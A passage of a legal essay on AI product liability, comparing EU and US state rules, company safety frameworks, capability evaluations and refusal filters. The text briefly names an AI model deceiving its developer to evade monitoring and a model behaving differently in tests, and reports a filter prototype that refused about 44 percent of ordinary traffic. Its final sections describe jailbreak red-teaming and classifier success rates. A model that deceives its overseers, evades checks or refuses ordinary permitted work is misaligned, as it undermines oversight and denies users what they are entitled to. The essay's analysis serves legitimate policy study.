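These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to reduce a risk, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes these powers as a sequence in which the office first requests documents, then evaluates the model if the documents are not enough.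 According to the European Commission, the office still prefers to begin with technical discussions. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion.

### "Unreasonable risk" in SB 1047

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), came closest to writing a tort standard into a rule that applied before harm. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train, and some expensive fine-tuned versions of them. Before training began, the developer needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. Critical harms included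 mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

The developer then had to take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it internally for most purposes. The duty to look for a dangerous capability therefore depended on computing power, but what the developer could do next depended on how much risk remained.

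"Unreasonable" normally implies some weighing. Judge Leventhal read the same phrase in the vehicle safety Act as a balance between safety and cost, and a California court might have read SB 1047 the same way. But the bill's guidance on reasonable care dealt only with the developer's conduct. A court was to consider how good the safety protocol was, whether the developer followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated the risks. The guidance did not mention the model's benefits or whether a safer version was possible. That makes SB 1047 closer to negligence than to the risk-utility test, except that the attorney general could sue even if no one had been injured.

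The penalties were less preventive than the duties. The attorney general could ask a court to stop any violation, but could seek the main fines only if a violation had caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a model with computing costs of $1 billion, the maximum fine was $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one.

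In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Newsom (2024) objected that size and cost were poor measures of a model's danger. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one. The first objection supports a trigger based on tested capability, while the second supports one based on use, as in the parts of the AI Act that deal with hiring or infrastructure. Newsom still supported acting early, agreeing with the bill's author that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before protecting the public.

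### What California and New York enacted instead

A year later, on 29 September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 the stricter of the two. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the same objection about small models applies. The larger change was to the duty, which is now mostly to explain and report.

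A developer with annual revenue above 500 million dollars must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework must describe the thresholds the company uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies as a result, and how it reviews those thresholds and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than 1 billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. Risks from information publicly available in much the same form do not count.

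If tests showed that a model could guide a novice through an attack on a power grid, SB 1047 would have required the developer to add safeguards and barred it from releasing the model while an unreasonable risk remained. SB 53 requires the developer to publish a summary of its assessment and do what it committed to in its framework, but nothing else in the law forbids a release that the framework allows.

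This gives companies a reason to promise little. The attorney general can seek a penalty from a developer that breaks a demanding framework but not from a developer that follows a lax one. Publication is supposed to counter that by letting customers, journalists and rival companies see a weak framework and ask about it. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But these pressures work only on companies that care about criticism. A $1 million penalty probably adds little pressure, since a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 13 minutes.

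The duty to report incidents mostly begins after harm. Developers have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the listed incidents involve actual harm, such as a death after someone steals a model's weights. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use, every three months by default.

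New York ended up with nearly the same law. The bill that its legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In her memorandum, she criticised the bill's obligations as lacking "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* omits this prohibition. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties from 10 million and 30 million dollars to 1 million and 3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports.

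New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. Davis Polk, a law firm, notes that developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days, and that an office in New York's Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules. That power could matter more than the law's present text, because the office may add reporting requirements without another vote by the legislature. Both state laws face some uncertainty because President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that contemplated suing states over AI laws the administration considers too burdensome.

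### The companies' own thresholds

SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely on a practice that the largest developers had already adopted. In a safety framework, a company names a capability it considers dangerous, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, and chooses tests to detect it. It then specifies the safeguards it must have in place before releasing a model that has that capability, or in some cases before developing it further. Those might be stronger filters, closer monitoring of users or better protection against theft of the weights. These frameworks are closer to a true capability trigger than the statutes are, because the safeguards depend on test results rather than on the size of the training run.

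Test results are often unclear, so a company also needs a rule for doubtful cases. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons, although it had not confirmed this.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI progress. The company can meet it through either observed or expected acceleration. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

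A trigger based on expectation leaves time to prepare safeguards before the dangerous model exists, but is hard for outsiders to check. Five days earlier the evaluator METR, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that most of the increase probably came from AI's help with research. Anthropic had given METR internal data, but it redacted from the published assessment most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could help others accelerate too. Readers therefore cannot easily judge whether the company had already passed the threshold.

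Such an announcement might also help the plaintiff in a later lawsuit under section 2(b), since a developer that has publicly forecast a capability can hardly claim the risk was unforeseeable. The plaintiff would still have to connect that capability to the injury. Lawyers might therefore advise companies to forecast less, which would make the frameworks less useful to everyone else.

Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already have legal force in American negligence law, because courts can use them as a guide when deciding what care was reasonable. Such standards could also help as evidence in a design defect case. If one developer's framework requires a particular filter for models with a given capability, someone injured by a rival's model without that filter could cite the framework to show that the filter was feasible. The rival could reply that a written commitment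 does not prove that the filter works.

### The June withdrawal and the leaked bill

The strongest American action against frontier models so far relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad, rather than on an AI safety statute. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, describes the result as licensing in practice.

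Export controls do not require an injury, so the government could act in days. But a developer needs to know what would make its model acceptable. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. An order without published criteria gives other developers much less guidance than a design defect case, in which the plaintiff usually proposes a safeguard.

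A confidential Anthropic bill, which the company had circulated in Congress and Politico published on 16 October, took nearly the opposite approach. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main proposal already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic promised to rewrite that part because the wording was "not precise enough".

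Requiring a court's approval would protect developers from arbitrary orders, but "imminent" is a much stricter standard than SB 1047's "unreasonable". Suppose a model adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. The expected loss is 1,000 deaths a year, which most people would call unreasonable if a cheap safeguard could prevent it. But the attack is very unlikely in any given month, so a judge might well find that it wasn't imminent. Tamlyn Hunt's suit against OpenAI failed partly because of a similar requirement.

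### A liability bill built around capability

Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, gives state legislatures a way to write capability into design defect law. It classifies frontier models as products, even if the developer delivers them as a service, and treats their harmful outputs as part of the product. That would avoid much of the argument in *Garcia* over how to separate an app from its words, although a developer could still raise a First Amendment defense.

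Under the bill, a frontier model must be able to perform tasks in at least two areas of human thinking, such as language and planning. It must also have capabilities that would let it cause death, substantial injury or illness, severe psychological harm or significant disruption of critical infrastructure "if the model were to operate without meaningful human control". Computing power appears only in the definition of a developer, where it is one of two ways to qualify.

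Suppose a model can operate the controls of a water plant, but its developer has built it so that an engineer must approve every command. The definition covers the model despite this safeguard. A court would consider the approval step later, when deciding whether the model was defective. This division is sensible, because a developer could otherwise escape the law by pointing to a safeguard that nobody had examined. However, the definition is very broad. Many ordinary chatbots could cause severe psychological harm to someone, so the bill would cover many models that most people wouldn't call frontier models.

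To decide whether a model is defective, courts would apply the state's existing tests and also consider factors that the bill lists under three headings:

- control mechanisms, including whether a person could realistically have understood what the model was doing and stopped it in time,
- safety and security protocols, including refusals and filters that are "reasonably robust" against foreseeable attempts to get around them,
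- testing before release, including capability evaluations and independent attempts to break the safeguards.

The bill doesn't replace the requirement of a reasonable alternative design in states that have one, but the factors can help identify an alternative. A plaintiff could propose the same model with an approval step or a stronger filter. Testing is harder to treat as an alternative design because it is conduct. Ramakrishnan's worry about confusing conduct with design applies here too, although the bill is at least explicit that courts should consider both.

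Developers of open-weight models would be especially exposed to liability. A developer is not liable as the manufacturer if it proves that someone else substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. A change does not count as a substantial alteration if the developer should have known that the release would enable it. People commonly fine-tune open-weight models to remove their refusals, so a developer would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen this.

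Although the bill takes account of what a model can do, a developer, distributor or deployer is liable only if a defective model caused harm and that party's own acts or omissions were a proximate cause. If a company released an unfiltered model that testers had shown could help make a nerve agent, nobody could recover damages under the bill until someone was hurt. The main duty that applies before any harm occurs is to keep records of testing, monitoring and incidents for at least six years after release. If the developer cannot produce these records in a later case, the court may assume that they would have weakened its defence.

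### When breaking a safety law proves a defect

A safety rule that applies before anyone is harmed can also settle whether a product was defective in a later lawsuit. Under section 4 of the Restatement (Third), a product that does not comply with an applicable safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risks that the rule was meant to reduce. If a regulation required blade guards on power saws, a carpenter injured by an unguarded saw would not have to show that a guard was worth its price, because the regulator would already have made that judgment. The carpenter would still have to prove that the missing guard caused the injury.

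Compliance has a weaker effect. A jury may treat it as evidence that the design was sound, but under section 4 it does not settle the question. Safety rules often set a minimum, and they can become outdated. A saw's guard might meet a twenty-year-old regulation even though a much better one costs two dollars more. The main exception is when a federal law displaces state claims altogether, which is one reason developers care so much about the wording of any federal AI statute.

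The AI LEAD Act, the U.S. Senate bill that would create a federal product liability claim for AI, copies both halves of section 4 almost word for word. Its noncompliance clause applies to claims that a developer failed to take reasonable care over a design, but it only deems the product defective, so a claimant might have to prove the developer's carelessness separately. The Future of Life Institute's bill includes only the half about compliance, under which following a regulation, a voluntary standard or industry practice "does not by itself defeat liability".

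These clauses would be most powerful if a statute required particular safeguards for particular capabilities, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly require documents. A developer that fails to publish a transparency report has broken the law, but the missing report doesn't make the model more dangerous, and a court might doubt that a disclosure law is a product safety statute. A claimant would have a better argument if the developer had committed in its framework to filter questions about weapons and then released the model without the filter. SB 53 requires developers to comply with their frameworks, so the developer would have violated the statute through the design of the product itself.

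Even then, the breach would count only for the risks that the statute addresses. SB 53 addresses incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The family of one person poisoned with a model's help would struggle to rely on it, and the Raines could hardly use it at all. The RAISE Act states that it creates no private right to sue over violations, but it preserves existing rights and remedies. An injured person could still bring an ordinary tort claim and offer a violation as evidence, though a New York court might hesitate to treat the violation as conclusive.

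The connection to defect law is stronger in Europe. Under the new Product Liability Directive, breaching certain mandatory safety rules raises a presumption that a product is defective. The duty to mitigate systemic risks in Article 55 of the AI Act might count as one of those rules, since systemic risks include foreseeable harm to public health and safety. A developer would probably reply that Article 55 protects the public at large and does not set a safety requirement for each user. No court could have settled the point, because the directive does not yet apply to any product.

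## What can capability evaluations prove about a defect?

Safety statutes, model bills and companies' own policies all rely on capability evaluations, which test what a model can do when someone seriously tries to bring out the ability. In a lawsuit, the results could be evidence that the developer could have foreseen a danger, or of how careful it was. A plaintiff's argument that more testing would itself have been the safer design would be weak, because a test alone doesn't change the product.

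### Evidence or design

Foreseeability matters most in states that follow section 2(b). If a developer's own staff got a model to write working attack code, the company can hardly claim that an attack was unforeseeable. Skipping the test would not necessarily help, because under the Restatement's commentary a seller is presumed to know whatever reasonable testing would have revealed.

Evidence that a developer took care is relevant mainly to negligence claims. Developers already rely on such evidence, as OpenAI does in its defence against the Raines' lawsuit. Ramakrishnan looked for a case in which a developer had argued instead that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour, and found none.

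A design claim compares two products, and a capability evaluation does not by itself produce a different product. Suppose a developer releases a model without testing whether it can plan attacks on power grids. If the developer had run the test and released the model unchanged, users would have received the same parameters and filters. In Hand's formula, the test alone does not reduce the probability of harm.

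Testing affects the design only when the developer acts on the result. A developer might turn the failures that testers find into new training examples, or add a filter when a score passes a set level. The plaintiff would then do better to propose the retrained or filtered model as the alternative design, and offer the test as evidence that the developer should have known the change was needed. This probably holds even under the AI LEAD Act, whose definition of design includes testing, because the plaintiff would still need an alternative that reduced the risk.

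Tests are also the most direct way to show that a proposed alternative works. If the alternative is a filter, for example, an expert could attack the model with and without it, using the same methods and number of attempts, and compare how often the attacks succeed.

### How testers measure an ability

In the simplest evaluation, testers give a model tasks with known answers and compare its score with those of human experts. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, includes results on a set of virology questions, some with images. Experts averaged 22.1 percent, Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4 percent, and Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 48.3 percent. These results show that the models know a lot of virology and can apply it to written problems, but they don't show that anyone could use the models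 to make a virus.

Testers also have to try hard enough to bring out what a model can do. Anthropic ran many of its biology tests on a "helpful-only" version of its model, which lacks the safeguards that make the model refuse, so that refusals would not hide an ability. It also gave the model research tools, rewrote prompts after studying failures, and reported the highest score from several versions on automated tests. A lawyer who reads a reassuring result should find out which version the testers used, what tools it had and how long they let it run.

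A model's success in a capability evaluation proves more than its failure does. If a model breaks into a test network once, it has the ability, whereas a failure may only mean that the testers gave up too early. Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. Evaluations are therefore better at showing that a danger exists than that a product is safe, which makes them more useful to plaintiffs than to developers.

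Anthropic also asked more than a dozen biology specialists to probe Mythos Preview and rate its help towards a catastrophic weapon on a scale from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which meant that the model saved an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. Experts can notice things that a fixed set of questions misses, such as the model's tendency to recommend needlessly complicated methods. But their ratings are opinions, and several found the model most helpful on the subjects they knew least about, where one expert warned that people may fail to spot its errors.

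In a controlled study, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model and compare their performance. Such a study comes closest to answering the causation question a court would face, which is whether the person who did the harm could have done it without the model.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical biology laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus from gene therapy. One group had only the internet, while the other also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers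 that normally block dangerous content.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded against 55.3 percent, and got further through the steps of most tasks. But the models often gave that group wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

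So few people finished that the main result is very uncertain. The researchers therefore pooled all the tasks in a later analysis and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Suppose a model multiplies the chance of success by R and never causes anyone to fail who would otherwise have succeeded. The share of successful users who needed it is then

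1 − 1/R.

For R = 1.42, the share is about 30 percent, so a successful user would more likely than not have succeeded anyway. The share exceeds one half only when R is above 2. Judges in some drug and chemical cases have similarly asked whether exposure more than doubled the risk. A plaintiff might have better evidence than an average, such as chat logs showing that a poisoner was stuck until the model corrected a mistake.

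The effect of AI is much larger on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult laboratory questions, their average score rose from 5.1 to 27.7 percent. In a poisoning case, the developer would rely on the laboratory trial and the victim's family would rely on the computer tasks. The laboratory trial is closer to what a poisoner has to do, but it tested models that are now more than a year old and much weaker than the best current ones.

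Anthropic's own trial for Mythos Preview fell between the two. Biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 mistakes, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used Opus 4.6. Even the best protocol had two. The groups were small. Making fewer mistakes might not help a novice whose protocol still fails, but it could help someone skilled enough to correct the rest.

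Anthropic says it measures a model's help relative to the tools people had in 2023. That baseline is sensible for tracking progress, but a court deciding causation would have to consider the tools available when the harm occurred. A model could help a poisoner far more than the tools of 2023 and still add nothing to what a rival's model already offered.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest case of test results changing a release concerns computer security. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to a limited group of organisations that maintain important software, under terms that restricted them to security work.

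*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests comparing Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6. In one, the models were asked to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits, or working attacks. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. In another, Anthropic ran the models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash each could cause. Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched targets, while Opus 4.6 never took full control of a program.

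The team also had the model look for flaws that nobody had reported, since it could not have memorised those from its training data. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model in the evening for an attack and had a working one by morning. Carlini and his colleagues write that these abilities came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy rather than from explicit training.

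Outsiders could not check most of these claims at first, because over 99 percent of the flaws were still unpatched and describing them would have helped attackers. But the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 percent of expert-level security challenges. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

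The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model paid no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended company. But the model was still improving when it reached AISI's computing limit. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a newer version of Mythos later completed all of AISI's attack simulations. A test result describes one version of a model at one computing limit, and a developer that treats it as the most its models can do may soon be wrong.

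Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an independent review of the public evidence, combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well models build exploits. It placed the model about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. Some of the scepticism had come from tests of an early version that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

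Epoch AI was less sure about the model's practical value for finding flaws. Serious flaws reported by 21 organisations rose to 262 percent above their 2025 level in May, but Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so heavier spending may explain much of the rise. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Earlier AI tools had apparently found most of curl's flaws already.

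Someone injured by an attack that required a difficult exploit could use the benchmarks to argue in court that Mythos Preview added a real danger. If the attacker had needed help only to find the flaw, the developer could reply that an older model would have found it too.

### Restricted access as an alternative

According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic was most concerned that the model could both build the parts of an attack and combine them into a complete attack. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix the most important systems before models with similar abilities became widely available. It restricted the model voluntarily, and a footnote in the system card makes clear that its safety policy did not require this. This undercuts the view that a capability trigger needs a fixed threshold to work, although companies can also decide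 against voluntary restrictions.

If a rival released an equally capable model to everyone, a person injured by attacks carried out with it could point to Project Glasswing as evidence that testing could reveal the danger and that a safer release was feasible. Restricted access is less clearly a *design*. Mythos Preview has the same parameters whoever uses it, so a court might treat the choice of customers as a decision about distribution and consider it under negligence. The plaintiff could reply that the judge in *Garcia* treated a missing age check as part of an app's design, and that a missing check on who may use a hacking tool is similar.

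The rival would probably also deny that restricting its model would have prevented the attack. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that progress in open-weight models has made the question of whether to restrict Mythos moot. If the attacker could have downloaded an equally good model, keeping the rival's model from him would not have stopped him. A court would need to know which models were available on the day of the attack, because a seven-month lead is enough time for many attacks.

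### Would a test have prevented the injury?

The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks proof of causation is a serious weakness in negligence law as applied to AI. He made the general case for relying on liability in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). In later work, which Ramakrishnan discusses, he considers a plaintiff who is injured by a model's bad advice and proves that the developer carelessly skipped some safety tests. She must still prove that the tests would have led the developer to withhold the model or add safeguards, and that this would have prevented her injury. That may be very hard, because nobody can trace how the model arrived at its advice.

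Causation becomes harder to prove with each step between the test and the injury. For the model with a hidden tendency to give dangerous medical advice, two steps were enough to bring the chance that a test would have prevented the injury below one half. If a criminal uses an untested model to attack a hospital's network, the hospital must show that a test would have revealed the ability, that the developer would then have added a filter, and that the filter would have stopped this criminal. If the hospital bases its claim on the missing filter instead of the missing test, it must show only that the filter would have stopped the criminal, which is another reason to base the claim on the safeguard.

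Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement to prove causation when the ordinary rule would defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. One example is the heeding presumption. When a company fails to warn of a danger, the injured person can rarely prove that she would have followed a warning, so many courts let the jury presume that she would have.

In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman died of a rare lung disease after a naval hospital told her to take twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug. Nobody could show directly that the extra dose, rather than the drug itself, caused the disease. Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may find that the negligence caused it.

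An older case that Ramakrishnan cites, *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), is more like a case in which a test was never run. A sailor fell overboard, and his shipmates had last seen him more than five hours before anyone noticed he was gone. The captain did not search for him. Nobody could know whether a search would have found him alive, but the appeal court still held the defendant liable for full damages.

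These precedents should help most when the skipped test was meant to detect the kind of harm that followed, as when a developer does no security testing and its model then breaks into a hospital's computers. They would help much less if the developer had instead skipped a biology test. In *Zuchowicz*, the overdose also acted directly on the patient, whereas a test can prevent harm only if the developer acts on the results.

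Courts could fill that gap with a presumption, like the one about warnings, that a developer would have acted on a bad result. To rebut it, the company would have to persuade a jury that it would have released the model anyway. Few companies would want to say that, since it would make them look reckless. Weil's objection is strongest where a developer ran most of the reasonable tests but missed one, because judges relax the proof requirement mainly when the carelessness is clear.

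### Reasons not to look

A company that tests its product for a danger may create evidence that is later used against it before a jury. Test results can show that the product was able to cause the harm and that the company knew this. That knowledge can support punitive damages, which courts award in addition to compensation when a defendant's conduct was outrageous or reckless. Ramakrishnan notes that makers of toxic substances have long faced this problem. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from investigating or documenting risks.

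Suppose there is a 1 in 5 chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. If it does, there is a 5 percent chance that someone will use the model to cause a billion dollars of harm. A test that always detects the ability costs 1 million dollars, and a safeguard that removes the danger costs 30 million. Without either, the expected harm is 10 million dollars. Testing the model, and adding the safeguard only if the test finds the ability, costs 7 million on average, so a sensible society would want the test.

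Now suppose that victims can trace and recover only 40 percent of the harm. Without a test, the company expects to pay 4 million dollars. If it tests, finds the ability and releases the model unchanged, punitive damages equal to the compensation would raise its expected bill from 20 million to 40 million dollars, so it would rather buy the safeguard. Testing would then cost the company 7 million dollars on average, compared with 4 million if it doesn't test. The punitive damages would make the company act on a bad result, but it would still save money by not testing.

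Real companies have other reasons to test. They want to sell models that work, many of their staff care about safety, and Anthropic voluntarily published its alarming results about Mythos Preview. A jury may also punish a company for deliberately remaining ignorant. Still, Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that the companies best placed to foresee harm from AI currently have the least incentive to try, because only careful study, not common sense, reveals how a model will behave.

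Changing the standard of liability does not remove the problem. Even under strict liability, the victim must prove causation. Test results could help prove it, and they would still support punitive damages. Ramakrishnan points out that the need to prove causation can even favour the developer of a riskier release. A developer that runs a model on its own servers usually has logs showing who used it, while the victim of an attack that used an open-weight model may never find out which model the attacker ran.

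### Making developers test

The simplest fix is to require testing, so that a developer cannot gain by skipping it. The EU's AI Act already does this for the most capable models. But somebody has to decide which tests are good enough, and tests go out of date quickly, so a fixed list would soon let companies comply without learning much. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview reached the top of many of the company's most objective evaluations, which left it relying more on staff impressions and trends. Anthropic also found late in the process that some oversights had put it at risk of underestimating the model.

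Record-keeping rules can discourage companies from destroying bad test results or failing to write them down. Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, for instance, a court may assume that missing records would have hurt the developer's case. Such a rule does much less to discourage companies from skipping a test, unless the law also requires the test.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that wrongfully injures someone without having hired competent, independent evaluators to investigate that kind of risk. In the example above, if the extra damages equalled the ordinary compensation, releasing the model untested would cost the company 8 million dollars on average, so testing would become the cheaper choice at 7 million. For catastrophes too large for the company to pay for, he suggests making its officers and directors personally liable. But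 he doubts that any such change would be enough, and thinks independent bodies need legal power to check developers' work before anyone is hurt.

Outside evaluators also have conflicts of interest. Former employees of the leading developers founded many of the main testing organisations, and Ramakrishnan thinks it reasonable to suppose that many of these experts still hold shares or options in the companies they left. The organisations also depend on developers' goodwill for access to models, so they could lose future work if they publish a harsh report. A legal right of access would remove that dependence. Government testers such as AISI avoid some of the financial ties, but they compete with the developers for the same few experts.

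Courts or legislatures could also reward good testing. Van der Merwe and colleagues propose that a statute could treat investigating and documenting risks as evidence of care. Rane would go further and have courts presume that AI behaves less predictably than people do. A developer could answer this presumption with public analyses of the model's behaviour, independent tests on a representative sample of real uses, and data and code that others can check. This would encourage testing without requiring a regulator to specify every test. It is also safer than giving full immunity to companies that meet a standard. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that such immunity would reduce the incentive to do more.

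Rane's conditions suit ordinary failures, such as a biased hiring tool, better than dangerous capabilities. Hardly anyone tries to build a weapon, so a representative sample of real uses would contain few attempts or none, and testers would have to test for the ability directly. Publishing all the results would also be reckless when they include thousands of unpatched flaws. A court could instead accept a confidential report from an independent evaluator that had full access to the model. The benefit should also depend on what the developer did with the results. Otherwise, a company could run excellent tests, release a dangerous model unchanged and still claim the benefit.

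## Do refusal training and filters count as a safer design?

An injured person who blames a missing safeguard could propose refusal training or a filter as the reasonable alternative design. Developers' tests of their own safeguards show roughly how well they work and what drawbacks they have, but nearly all the figures come from companies that sell the models.

### Training a model to refuse

In refusal training, the developer collects dangerous requests, along with harmless ones that resemble them, and has people or another model score the answers. Training then adjusts the model's parameters so that it more often declines the dangerous requests and answers the harmless ones. Refusal training adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, and the leading companies already do it, so a plaintiff could easily prove that it was available and affordable.

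It is harder to prove that refusal training would have stopped a determined person, because a request that looks unlike the training examples may still get an answer. A jailbreak is an attempt to get past a safeguard in this way, and a universal jailbreak works on most of the dangerous questions in a field.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, compared refusal training and filters on a sample of prompts that hired testers had written to extract information about weapons. A prompt counted as successful if the answer was at least half as detailed as one from a model without safeguards. About 16 percent of the prompts succeeded against a model with no refusal training and about 14 percent against one that had it. Adding a filter on requests cut the rate to 2 percent, and also adding one on answers cut it to 0.5 percent.

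Refusal training does more for the public than the small drop from 16 to 14 percent suggests, because the testers had disguised their questions so heavily that even the model without refusal training seldom gave a useful answer. A refusal-trained model will usually refuse someone who asks plainly for help with a poison. But when the team tried a large set of machine-generated jailbreaks on another refusal-trained model, 86 percent succeeded. A plaintiff could therefore rely on refusal training as the missing safeguard if the attacker was impulsive, but would need to propose a filter if the attacker was persistent.

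### How a filter works

Anthropic's filters start from a written list of rules, which it calls a constitution. The rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not advice on acquiring restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training writes many requests and answers, some allowed by the rules and some forbidden. Anthropic adds translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks, then trains separate models, called classifiers, to tell harmful from harmless text.

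In the 2025 system, one classifier checked the user's request and another checked the answer as the model wrote it. With each new word or word fragment, the second classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful, and the system cut the answer off if the estimate passed a threshold. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless answers.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got it to answer ten forbidden questions. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten, even at half the normal level of detail. But the prototype also refused about 44 percent of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, so a jury would be very unlikely to consider it a reasonable alternative.

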